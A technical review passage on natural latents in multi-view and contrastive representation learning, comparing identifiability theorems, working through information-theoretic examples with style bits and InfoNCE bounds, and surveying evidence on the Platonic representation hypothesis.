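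This is the isomorphism of natural latents, proved for exact conditions and continuous variables. In the older terms that Karakasis and Saad use, only the common factor and its recodings satisfy both the Gács-Körner and Wyner constraints. No method that relies only on the two conditions could recover more, so the phrase "up to an invertible function" in these theorems doesn't reflect a weakness of the training methods.

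Wentworth and Lorell also have approximate versions of their result, which these identifiability theorems lack, but the errors are measured in entropy, which is hard to apply to continuous factors.

Lyu and colleagues assume more than mediation needs, because they also require the private factors to be independent of the common factor. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos don't assume this independence. When there are two modalities, Benhamza and colleagues also assume both redundancy and mediation, since each modality determines the shared latents and the modality-specific latents are independent given the shared ones.

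Training, however, never checks mediation. Karakasis and Saad observe that these methods reward agreement between the codes and only assume that the data satisfy conditional independence. Suppose that two microphones in different rooms record the same speaker, and that both rooms are a little noisier on busy weekdays. The noise levels are then dependent given the voice, though neither can be determined from the other recording. Two encoders that agree perfectly would still return at most the voice, and their agreement would not show that the voice leaves some of the dependence unexplained. Methods that fit a generative model by likelihood, such as deep variational CCA, impose mediation but not redundancy, so they cannot single out one of the many mediators.

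A latent that meets both conditions may also not be the one a researcher wants. Karakasis and Saad warn that none of these methods can distinguish the factor of interest from anything else the views share, such as a disturbance from the recording equipment. If both microphones pick up the same electrical hum clearly enough for each recording to determine it, the hum is part of the common factor and of the natural latent.

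### Views that share no latent exactly

Karakasis and Saad describe Hans Witsenhausen's test for whether two views have a non-constant redundant latent. It uses their maximal correlation, the highest correlation achievable between a function of one view and a function of the other. Under mild conditions, such a latent exists exactly when the maximal correlation is 1. For two Gaussian variables, the maximal correlation is the absolute value of their ordinary correlation.

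Han and colleagues assume in their 2025 theorem that all correlations between the latents of the two views are strictly below 1, so the maximal correlation is too. This rules out every redundant latent except constants. The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues also rules them out, because any latent vector on the sphere can have any other as its partner. If a function of the first view always equals a function of the second, both must therefore be constant. In the colour wheel example at $\kappa=2$, the two hues share about 0.82 bits of information, but their Gács–Körner common part is zero.

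These theorems recover the latents of one view, which together are a recoding of the whole view. A whole view is always a mediator, but here it is a very poor redundant latent because the other view leaves infinite uncertainty about its exact value. Recovering a latent up to a rotation is a much tighter result than recovering one up to an invertible function, but the latent recovered here is further from being natural. The grade of identifiability therefore doesn't determine how well a latent satisfies mediation and redundancy, the two conditions for a natural latent.

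Some of the noisy models do contain an unobserved mediator. In the model of Gresele and colleagues, the views are independent given the sources, and in the 2026 subspace theorem of Han and colleagues, they are independent given the common factor. But no noisy view determines the sources or the common factor, so both theorems identify only noisy versions of them.

Gresele and colleagues recover the sources themselves from infinitely many views with independent additive noise, under further conditions. Such views can be divided into two infinite halves, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend for die rolls. The halves are independent given the sources, and if the conditions hold for each half, each half determines the sources. The sources are then an exact natural latent between the halves. With any finite number of views, some redundancy error remains. For Gaussian sources and noise, it approaches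 half a bit per source as the number of views grows, as with the biased die.

### Latents that only some views contain

With three or more views, redundancy requires each view alone to determine the latent, and mediation requires all the views to be independent given the latent. A mediator over all the views also mediates between any two of them, so it must determine everything that any two views share. A redundant latent, however, can contain only what every view shares.

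In the four-view example of Yao and colleagues, every view contains $z_1$ and $z_2$, and each of the other four latents appears in three views. A mediator over all four views must determine all six latents, because each appears in at least two views. A redundant latent must be a function of $z_1$ and $z_2$. No latent can be both a mediator and redundant, because the six latents have a positive density on an open region, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ cannot determine the other four.

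Blocks shared by three views fail for the same reason. Views 1, 2 and 3 share $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, but views 1 and 2 also share $z_5$. The theorem recovers eleven blocks, but only the six shared by pairs of views can be natural latents, and only if the remaining latents are independent given the block. For views 1 and 2, $z_4$ and $z_6$ must be independent given the other four latents.

Karakasis and Saad give a more extreme case, taken from Liu, Xu and Chen. Let $U$, $V$ and $T$ be independent bits. The first view contains $U$ and $V$, the second $V$ and $T$, and the third $T$ and $U$, and each view also has independent noise. Every pair of views has a one-bit natural latent. The three views together have no bit in common, so their Gács–Körner common part is zero, but any mediator must carry all three bits. Adding a view never raises the Gács–Körner quantity and never lowers Wyner's,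 so views that share latents in pairs get further from having a natural latent as more are added.

Grouping the views restores a natural latent. In Yao and colleagues' example, views 1 and 2 together determine all six latents, and so do views 3 and 4, so the full set of six is a natural latent between the two groups. It isn't interesting, since it only recodes all the data, and computing it takes two views. Karakasis and Saad point out that a model could not compute any common factor from a single view if the views determine it only jointly, and they know of no identifiability theorem for such factors.

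The table compares the main theorems. Several of them need an extra condition to exclude maps that overlap themselves, and this condition is assumed in the last column.

| Theorem | Redundancy assumed | Mediation assumed | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, augmented images | Yes, through fixed content and invertible mixing | No | Content, up to an invertible function |
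| Daunhawer and colleagues, pictures and captions | Yes | Only if the two versions of the style are independent given the content | Content, up to an invertible function |
| Yao and colleagues, any set of views | Yes, for latents in every view of the set | No | Those latents, as a block |
| Lyu and colleagues, two views | Yes | Yes, through mutual independence | Common factor and private factors, each up to an invertible function |
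| Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, two or more views | Yes | Yes | Common factor, up to an invertible function |
| Benhamza and colleagues, two modalities | Yes | Yes | Shared latents, as a block |
| Gresele and colleagues, noisy views | No | Yes, by the sources | Each view's noisy sources, one by one |
| Han and colleagues (2026), noisy mixtures | No | Yes, by the common factor | Correlated directions of each view |
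| Han and colleagues (2025), correlated Gaussians | No | No separate common latent | All latents of each view, up to a linear map and a shift |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, latents on a sphere | No | No separate common latent | All latents of each view, up to a rotation |

The table omits theorems on unpaired domains, such as that of Timilsina and colleagues, because mediation and redundancy are both conditions on the joint distribution of paired views.

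### A style bit that sometimes flips

The following example is an original one and comes from none of the papers. It gives numbers for how far content can be from a natural latent. Let the content $C$ be 3 bits, with all eight values equally likely, and let the style $S$ be one fair bit that is independent of the content. The first view is $(C,S)$. The second is $(C,\tilde S)$, where $\tilde S$ differs from $S$ with probability $p$. Write

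$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

for the entropy in bits of a coin with bias $p$.

Content alone is exactly redundant. Its mediation error is what the two style bits still share,

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid C)=I(S;\tilde S)=1-h(p).$$

The latent that contains both content and style, $(C,S)$, is the whole first view, so it mediates exactly. The first view determines it, but the second leaves an uncertainty of

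$$H(C,S\mid X_2)=H(S\mid\tilde S)=h(p).$$

The two errors always add up to one bit. The table gives the values in bits.

| Chance $p$ of a flip | Mediation error of content alone | Redundancy error of content and style | Gács–Körner common part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

At $p=0.5$ the second style bit is independent of the first, so content alone is an exact natural latent. At $p=0$ the two style bits are always equal, so content and style together are an exact natural latent. The two latents have equal errors when $h(p)=\tfrac12$, at $p\approx0.11$. For smaller $p$, the latent that includes style is closer to being natural.

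The common part, by contrast, stays at 3 bits for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, because all four combinations of $S$ and $\tilde S$ can occur and so no non-constant function of the style always agrees across the views. It jumps to 4 bits at $p=0$, where the style bit never changes, and at $p=1$, where it always flips. The augmentation theorem covers only continuous latents, but its definition of content likewise treats a latent as style even if it changes in only one pair out of a million, and a code at the optimum must discard it.

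The half-bit errors at the crossover are large enough to matter. Suppose Alice keeps the content, Bob keeps the content and the style, and $p=0.11$. Each latent satisfies one condition exactly and misses the other by half a bit, yet Bob's latent has a whole bit that Alice's lacks. The theorem on mediators bounds this difference by the sum of Alice's mediation error and Bob's redundancy error, which is also one bit, so the bound is tight here. Two latents that are both roughly natural can therefore differ by the sum of their errors.

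At $p=0.1$, a latent outside the table lowers the largest single error from 0.47 to 0.30 bits, although its two redundancy errors sum to 0.60. It combines the content with a hidden bit from Wyner's solution for a pair of bits like $S$ and $\tilde S$, which Karakasis and Saad recount. The hidden bit differs from each of the pair with probability $\tfrac12(1-\sqrt{1-2p})$, or about 0.053 here. The combined latent mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of 0.30 bits from each view. No observer can compute the hidden bit from the views, because it involves randomness of its own.

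The same calculation works for more style latents if each varies independently of the others. Leaving a style latent out adds the information its two versions share to the mediation error. Including it adds the uncertainty that one version leaves about the other to the redundancy error. These two amounts sum to the latent's entropy, so including it adds less error when the two versions share more than half of that entropy. The hue with 256 levels has 8 bits of entropy, so leaving it out adds 1.2 bits of error and including it adds 6.8. Suppose there are two style bits, one that flips in 1% of pairs and one that is a fresh coin toss. The content plus the first bit mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of 0.08 bits, which makes it a good approximate natural latent. The augmentation theorem's definition of content leaves out the first bit, which gives a mediation error of 0.92 bits.

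Small departures from invertibility have a similar effect on the content itself. Suppose half of all mugs have a handle, and each photograph hides the handle's side with probability 0.1, independently of the other photograph. A photograph that hides that side can be paired with one that shows a handle or one that shows there is none. The common part therefore contains no information about whether the mug has a handle. The augmentation theorem does not apply, because the mixing function is no longer invertible. But the presence of a handle, taken as a latent, still explains all the dependence between the two photographs on this point, and either photograph leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.1 bits about it.

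## What a network trained on paired views would learn

If two views have a natural latent, a short argument suggests that contrastive training will find it. The argument makes no assumption about mixing functions, so it covers discrete latents, such as the kind of object in a picture, as well as continuous ones. It has four steps:

1. With unlimited data, InfoNCE is lowest when the network's score for a pair is the logarithm of $p(x_1,x_2)/(p(x_1)\,p(x_2))$, up to a term that depends on one view only.
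2. The score depends on the first view only through its code. The code must therefore keep all the information that the first view has about the second, which makes it a sufficient statistic and hence a mediator.
3. A mediator determines every redundant latent, so the code determines any natural latent.
4. If an exact natural latent exists, it is the smallest sufficient statistic.

Each step holds at an ideal optimum but weakens in a different way when training falls short of it. The argument also takes the two views as given.

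### The ideal score

Let $s(x_1,x_2)$ be the score, which is usually the dot product of the two codes divided by the temperature. As the number of candidates $N$ grows, the loss minus $\log N$ approaches the limit that Wang and Isola found, an alignment term plus a uniformity term, with $s$ in place of their scaled dot product. Any score implies a prediction of the second view from the first,

$$q(x_2\mid x_1)=\frac{p(x_2)\,e^{s(x_1,x_2)}}{Z(x_1)},$$

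where $Z(x_1)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $q$, the loss becomes

$$-I(X_1;X_2)+\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_2\mid x_1)\,\big\|\,q(x_2\mid x_1)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the prediction is exactly right, and then

$$s(x_1,x_2)=\log\frac{p(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)}+\log Z(x_1).$$

The symmetric loss also scores the network on picking the right first view given the second. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, show that the extra term must then be a constant. According to Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, the log-ratio minimises the expected loss for any batch size, and so for any number of candidates.

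For example, suppose that a photograph and its caption both determine which of eight equally likely kinds of object a scene contains, and share no other information. The kind is then an exact natural latent. The ratio is 8 for a photograph and a caption that agree on the kind, and 0 for any other pair.

### Why the code must mediate

If the score depends on $x_1$ only through a code $g_1(x_1)$, then so does the prediction $q$. The KL divergence splits into two parts, and the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value, the excess loss, is

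$$I\big(X_1;X_2\mid g_1(X_1)\big)+\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_2\mid g_1(x_1))\,\big\|\,q(x_2\mid g_1(x_1))\big)\Big].$$

The first part is the code's mediation error, as in the definition of a natural latent. The second measures how badly the score uses the information in the code. Neither part can be negative, so if the excess loss is zero, the code mediates exactly.

Lin and Mei prove this relation in a more general form. They measure how far a code is from being sufficient by the information it loses, $I(X_1;X_2)-I(g_1(X_1);X_2)$. This equals the mediation error because the code is a function of $X_1$, and they show that the excess loss bounds it. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) defines a sufficient encoder as one that loses none of this information.

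Their inequality can be combined with the theorem on mediators and redundant latents, although neither paper takes this step. For any latent $\Lambda$,

$$H\big(\Lambda\mid g_1(X_1)\big)\;\le\;\text{excess loss}+H(\Lambda\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda\mid X_2).$$

Suppose the photograph determines the kind of object, the caption leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about it, and training stops 0.1 bits above the lowest possible loss. The code for the photograph then leaves at most 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the kind, out of an initial 3. The bound also holds for any earlier layer that determines the code, because such a layer has at least as much information about the caption as the code does. Engineers usually keep a layer before the projector, so the bound applies to the part of the network they use.

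Two values of the first view are interchangeable for predicting the second if they give the same distribution $p(x_2\mid x_1)$, so the smallest sufficient statistic is a label for that distribution. If an exact natural latent exists, the distribution depends only on the latent's value, and different values give different distributions because the second view also determines the latent. The label and the natural latent are therefore the same up to renaming.

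### What else the code may keep

A sufficient statistic need not be the smallest one. The whole photograph is sufficient for the caption, and a network that stored it could still compute the ideal score. So the argument shows that the code contains the natural latent, but the code could also contain extra information.

With a dot-product score, however, extra information can't help when an exact natural latent exists. Replacing each code with the average code of all observations that share its latent value doesn't change the average dot product over true pairs, because the views are independent given the latent. The uniformity term is convex in the codes of either view, so averaging them cannot raise it. The averaged codes, which depend only on the latent, therefore do at least as well as the originals. This proof covers codes of length at most one, because averaging unit-length codes can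 shorten them. With a separate encoder for each view, two spare output dimensions can restore the full length without changing any score.

If the code keeps further detail at such an optimum, that detail can affect the score only through a term that depends on one view alone. For example, an image encoder could represent the photograph's grain in a direction that no caption's code uses.

This protection disappears when the natural latent is only approximate. Take two runs of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is uniform between 0 and 1. The smallest sufficient statistic of the first run is its exact number of heads, which has about 10 bits of entropy, and the second run leaves about 6 of those bits undetermined. An ideal contrastive code would keep the exact count, because even its last digit slightly shifts the odds for the second run. Rounding the count to the nearest ten would remove more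 than 3 bits and increase the mediation error by only a few hundredths of a bit. The loss is therefore slightly lower when the code keeps the last digit, even though that digit makes the code much less redundant.

The conflict is sharper in the example with three content bits and one style bit. When the style flips in 10% of pairs, matching styles add 0.85 bits to the log-ratio and differing styles subtract 2.32 bits. A sufficient code must therefore keep the style, but a code that agrees perfectly across views must discard it. No code can do both, because the views have no exact natural latent.

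The size of the code partly determines which demand dominates. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that their encoders filled spare outputs with style, and they attributed this to the entropy term. The style latents were also correlated across the views, so keeping them helped predict one view from the other.

### Exact sharing and bounded scores

In the example of eight kinds, the logarithm of the ratio is 3 bits for matching pairs and minus infinity for all others. A network that scores pairs by dividing a dot product of unit vectors by a fixed temperature cannot produce an infinite score, so it never reaches the lowest possible loss.

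This matters less than it seems for a small number of kinds. Eight unit vectors can be placed so that any two have a dot product of $-1/7$. If the code for each view is the vector for its kind, the excess loss is

$$\log\big(1+7e^{-8/(7\tau)}\big).$$

The excess loss is 0.78 bits at a temperature of $\tau=0.5$ and about 0.0001 bits at $\tau=0.1$. The code identifies the kind perfectly at both temperatures. The whole excess comes from the limited range of the score, so a large excess loss doesn't prove that the code has lost anything.

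The scores that real networks compute also have a limited number of dimensions. Gupta and colleagues note that CLIP's scores are bounded and low-rank, while the ideal score is generally neither. A network with a few hundred outputs can give each of a million kinds its own code, but it can't make all their pairwise scores equally low. In that case, the bound allows some loss of information but doesn't prove that any occurs.

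When the shared latent is continuous, such as an exact height, the views share infinitely many bits, so every bounded score has infinite excess loss and the inequality gives no guarantee. Any guarantee must then come from the theorems about agreement and uniformity, which make assumptions about smoothness and mixing.

Lin and Mei's finite-sample theorem has a similar limitation, since it requires the ratio to lie between $1/B$ and $B$ for some constant $B$. An exact natural latent with two or more values violates this condition, because some pairs have a ratio of zero. Adding a little noise makes the condition hold. If one caption in a thousand describes a randomly chosen scene, the ratio for mismatched kinds rises from 0 to 0.001, and $B$ can be 1,000. The kind shown in the photograph is still nearly a natural latent, since the caption leaves only about 0.013 bits of uncertainty about it.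 But the constant in the theorem grows with a power of $B$, so the guarantee weakens as the latent gets closer to exact.

They also analyse a loss whose ideal score is the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, and here they don't need to bound the ideal score. In the example, its values are 8 and 0, and a simple network can reach both. So for discrete latents, the obstacle comes from the logarithm in InfoNCE, and another contrastive loss can avoid it.

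### Limited data and imperfect training

Lin and Mei give an upper bound on the information lost by the code that minimises the training loss. The bound is the sum of two errors. The first is the lowest excess loss that any encoder in the chosen class can achieve. The second shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the total number of training pairs, and grows with the variety of functions in the class. It hardly depends on the batch size.

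For flexible networks this second error can be too large for the bound to be informative, because the bound must hold even for encoders that memorise their training pairs, such as the one that gives almost every pair the same code. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest training loss, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

Lin and Mei work through a case in which the constants can be computed. The data are Gaussian, and each augmentation wipes out everything except $p$ shared dimensions, adds noise of relative size $\sigma$, and rescales the result. The bound grows with a power of $e^\kappa$, where

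$$\kappa=\frac{p}{\sigma^2(\sigma^2+2)}.$$

With 16 shared dimensions, $e^\kappa$ is about 2 when $\sigma=2$ and about two trillion when $\sigma=0.5$. Less noise makes each view more informative about the shared part, which reduces the redundancy error, but it also makes this guarantee useless. The sufficient condition may be much stricter than what training needs, so this isn't evidence that contrastive learning fails on similar views.

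It is also hard to tell how large the excess loss is, because the lowest possible loss depends on the unknown mutual information between the views. Training gives only a partial estimate of that information because, as Ryu and colleagues explain, the InfoNCE estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates. If two views share 20 bits, the estimate can't reach that value without more than a million candidates, even with perfect scoring. A stable training loss therefore doesn't show that the code mediates.

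### The choice of views

Even a perfectly trained network finds a natural latent only between the views it receives. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly make the corresponding assumption that their two agents agree on some way to divide the observations into parts. They usually picture parts that are separate in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require this.

Augmented images are a different case, because a person decides what the two views have in common. Suppose a picture has a shape, a colour and a position. One network trains on pairs with randomly redrawn colours, and another on pairs with randomly redrawn positions. The natural latent is shape and position for the first kind of pair, and shape and colour for the second. The two codes share only the shape, so neither determines the other, even if both networks train perfectly on the same photographs. The translation theorem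 doesn't apply because the two kinds of pair have different joint distributions.

Karakasis and Saad draw a related distinction between views an engineer creates by augmentation, where the content is invariant by design, and views supplied by the world, where its invariance is a hypothesis about the data that has to be argued for in each case. Views supplied by the world are more interesting for natural latents, because the latent then reflects how the world is structured and depends less on an engineer's decision about what should not matter.

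An early experiment was of this kind. In 1992 Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton trained two small networks on neighbouring patches of a stereo image, which had only the local depth of the scene in common. They found that simply penalising the difference between the outputs usually made both networks constant. Their objective instead maximised

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{V(a+b)}{V(a-b)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two outputs and $V$ is the variance over training cases. Agreement makes the denominator small, and variation keeps the numerator large. The networks were meant to report depth without any labels, and depth is close to a natural latent here, since it connects the patches and each patch gives an estimate of it.

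In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, one part of a process's state has almost certainly stayed the same after some time $T$, while the rest no longer depends on its starting point. The unchanged part is then an approximate natural latent between the state now and the state after $T$. In a video of a kitchen, frames a second apart share the positions of people and the steam over a pan, while frames a day apart may share only the furniture and the layout of the room. The natural latent between two frames from the same camera therefore depends on the time between them.

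The collection of pairs matters as well as the way of making them. Gupta and colleagues ask when two networks trained on different web collections have the same ideal score. They treat each collection as a selection from one underlying distribution $p^\star$,

$$p^{(a)}(x_1,x_2)\;\propto\;u_a(x_1)\,v_a(x_2)\,p^\star(x_1,x_2),$$

where $u_a$ describes how collection $a$ favours some images and $v_a$ how it favours some captions. If the average chance of keeping a caption is the same whatever image it accompanies, and vice versa, the ideal scores for the two collections differ only by a constant.

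This condition is strong. A safety filter that removes captions about weapons more often than captions about mugs violates it, because the image already indicates which kind of caption to expect. An exact natural latent still survives such filters, as long as they keep some of everything. In the example of eight kinds, multiplying the probabilities by $u_a$ and $v_a$ changes how common each kind is, but photographs and captions still agree on the kind and are still independent given it. The code must therefore contain the same latent, even though the score for a matching pair changes.

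### Labels that both views carry

Several theories of self-supervised learning also start from information that two views share, but they ask whether a code will predict a label $Y$ that someone reveals later. Yao-Hung Hubert Tsai and colleagues, in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective* (2021), assume that the first view adds little information about the label once the second is known:

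$$I(Y;X_1\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon.$$

They prove that a code of the first view that keeps all its information about the second loses at most $\varepsilon$ bits of its information about the label. The proof resembles that of the theorem on mediators. For any code $T=g_1(X_1)$,

$$I(Y;X_1\mid T)\;\le\;I(X_1;X_2\mid T)+I(Y;X_1\mid X_2),$$

so the loss of information about the label is at most the mediation error plus $\varepsilon$.

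The assumption has the form of half of the weak version of redundancy, with the label in place of the latent. It is much easier to satisfy than the version with entropies, because neither view has to determine the label. Suppose the views are two photographs of the same evening sky and the label is whether it rains the next day. If both photographs show all the relevant clouds, neither adds information about the rain once the other is known, so $\varepsilon$ is zero. The photographs may still leave most of a bit of uncertainty about the rain, so the label isn't a redundant latent in the entropy sense. The label doesn't mediate between the photographs either, since they share far more than the chance of rain. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient code predicts rain as well as the photograph does, but it doesn't determine what else the code contains.

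Christopher Tosh, Akshay Krishnamurthy and Daniel Hsu, in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (2021), measure the same kind of assumption by prediction error. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the average squared differences between the best prediction of $Y$ from both views and the best prediction from the first or the second view alone. Averaging the second view's prediction over all second views that fit $x_1$ gives a prediction from $x_1$ whose squared distance from the best one is at most

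$$\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}\big)^2.$$

This prediction can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{X_2}\!\left[\frac{p(x_1,X_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(X_2)}\;\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_2]\right],$$

which is a weighted sum of density ratios. So if the code of $x_1$ consists of its ratios with a large sample of second views, a linear readout is enough. This is a useful addition, because sufficiency alone permits codes from which nobody could easily extract the label. It does require a code built from the ratios themselves, and ordinary networks learn a much shorter one.

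Marco Federici and colleagues come closest to natural latents, in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020). They too assume that each view makes the other superfluous for the label, and conclude that a code of one view that is sufficient for the other loses nothing about it. They then try to remove everything else by minimising

$$I(Z_1;X_1\mid X_2)+\lambda\,I(X_1;X_2\mid Z_1),$$

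where $Z_1$ is a code of the first view, possibly with added randomness, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The second term is the mediation error. The first is the redundancy error in its weak form, and the matching error for the other view is zero because $Z_1$ depends only on $X_1$. Their objective is therefore a weighted sum of the errors that define a weak natural latent, though they derived it for a different purpose. If both terms are zero, $Z_1$ is one.

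Ordinary contrastive training penalises only the second term. In the example of the style bit that flips in 10% of pairs, it always favours keeping the style if there is room. Federici and colleagues' objective slightly favours content with style at $\lambda=1$, and favours content alone when $\lambda$ is below about 0.9. The mutual informations are hard to compute, so in practice their method uses bounds and estimates instead, which makes the relation to natural latents only approximate.

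Removing what the views don't share also discards information that some tasks need. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) shows that the smallest sufficient code has less information about a task's label than the best code for that task. The difference is $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$, the information about the label that only the first view has. If a quarter of all mugs have a chip that photographs show and captions never mention, the difference is 0.81 bits for the task of sorting chipped mugs from whole ones. The paper therefore proposes training terms that retain more of what the views don't share. A natural latent between photographs and captions would also lack the information about chips, so there are good reasons to train a network meant for many purposes to learn more than natural latents.

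Lin and Mei allow for the mismatch between views and task with a separate error term. For a numerical target $h_\star$ it is

$$\varepsilon_{\mathcal G}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_\star(\text{augmented }x)-h_\star(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

the average squared change that an augmentation causes in the target. Their bound on the prediction error is proportional to this term plus a multiple of the square root of the information lost. A rotation leaves a person's age in a portrait unchanged, so it adds nothing, whereas recolouring ruins a target that depends on colour. No amount of training reduces $\varepsilon_{\mathcal G}$, because it depends only on the target and the augmentations.

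### Why optimised systems might converge

Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to appear in many kinds of system, not only contrastive networks, and give two informal reasons. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system whose reasoning must still hold when any single input is missing should tend to track it.

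Both reasons correspond to pressures in training on paired views. First, a code with few outputs can carry only limited information, and the loss rewards a code that predicts the other view. Second, rewarding agreement between the codes of different crops favours information that remains when part of the picture is removed. Where an exact natural latent exists, the two pressures favour the same variable, and the averaging argument makes part of this precise for dot-product scores.

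The narrow channel is the weaker analogy because a single real-valued output can in principle hold any amount of information. Having few outputs therefore restricts the code only through the smoothness of the network and the precision of its arithmetic. The coin example suggests that a channel of only a few bits would force the network to drop the final digits of the count, which do the most to violate redundancy and help the least with prediction.

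Wentworth and Lorell present these reasons as intuitions about a question that they say was not their paper's main focus. They prove no theorem about training, and their results on translation would hold even if no learning algorithm ever found a natural latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that ordinary concepts such as cars, trees and rolling can be grounded in natural latents, but through structures that combine several latents. One of its examples is a simple model of clusters with two sets of latents, each natural over different variables once the other is known. A single contrastive loss on one kind of pair does not target such a structure, because it rewards the code only for predicting one view from the other.

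## Evidence that separately trained networks share latents

No theorem shows that ordinary training leads to a natural latent, so the case for natural latents in real networks needs evidence from those networks. Most of this evidence is indirect. Researchers give separately trained networks the same inputs and compare their codes. If both networks' codes determine a natural latent, they must share at least that information. But networks may also agree because they have the same training data or architecture, or seem to agree because the similarity measure is biased.

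### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to pictures and texts.

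Their measure counts shared neighbours. Suppose two networks process the same 1,024 pictures. For each picture, we list the ten pictures whose codes lie closest to its own in the first network, and then do the same for the second. If the two lists have three pictures in common, that picture scores 0.3. The overall score is the average

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^a(i)\cap N_k^b(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_k^a(i)$ is the list of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in network $a$. Rotating or rescaling a code doesn't change the score.

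Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks on photographs of places. The networks that did well on many visual tasks agreed more with each other than the weak networks did. To compare vision networks with language models, which can't read the same input, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, and checked the vision network's neighbours of a picture against the language model's neighbours of its caption. Agreement rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text, but it only reached 0.16, where chance gives about 0.01 and identical neighbours give 1. Longer, more detailed captions raised the score. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong alignment plus noise or large differences that still need explaining.

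### Agreement after correcting the measures

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two biases that make large networks look more alike than they are. The first comes from width. Many studies use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pairwise similarities in one code with those in the other. Even if two $d$-dimensional codes are unrelated, their CKA on $n$ samples is roughly of order $d/n$, and $d/n$ goes as high as 8 in this literature. The second bias comes from depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 12 and 32 layers, that is the best of 384 comparisons, which would be high even if the networks were unrelated.

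Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that every picture has the wrong one, and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, many times. The threshold $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

so a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, and afterwards 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

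However, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the neighbour score is a coarse test when it uses ten neighbours out of 1,024. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, a vision network may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues compared the vision network DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on collections of increasing size.

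| Items in the collection | Score with 10 neighbours | Score with 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of networks of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so adding items doesn't by itself explain the drop. Agreement between vision and language networks also held steady when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection's size. Vision and language networks therefore agree on broad categories but disagree on how items are arranged within them.

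Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write captions of various lengths for ImageNet photographs, and agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of photographs by distance in each network and correlated the rankings. The correlation between vision and language networks was 51–58% of the correlation between two vision networks. With CKA, which mostly reflects the few directions in which a code varies most, the ratio was 83–92%.

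They also tested whether the trend had continued, using language models that beat the strongest one in the 2024 study on at least one benchmark. They measured these models' agreement with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 items. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the new agreement scores worse than their average would have. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

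A latent that is redundant between a photograph and its caption can contain only what both determine, which for most captions is little more than the broad kind of scene, so we should expect coarse agreement. The theory guarantees translation only up to an invertible function, which need not preserve distances or neighbours. It therefore doesn't require good agreement on neighbours, and the poor agreement on fine structure is weak evidence against natural latents.

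### Convergence without a natural latent

Huh and colleagues give three informal reasons to expect convergence. Fewer codes can solve many tasks than can solve only a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best code, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events $z_1,z_2,\dots$. Each modality is a one-to-one function of the event, so a picture and a caption of the same event determine each other. One contrastive network trains on pairs of pictures of events that occur close together in time, and another trains on pairs of captions chosen in the same way.

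At the optimum, each network's dot products equal the logarithm of the density ratio up to a constant, provided the code can represent these values. Since the observations are one-to-one, the ratio has the same value for two pictures as for their two captions, and hence

$$f_X(x_a)\cdot f_X(x_b)-c_X=f_Y(y_a)\cdot f_Y(y_b)-c_Y,$$

where $f_X$ and $f_Y$ are the encoders for pictures and captions and $c_X$ and $c_Y$ are constants.

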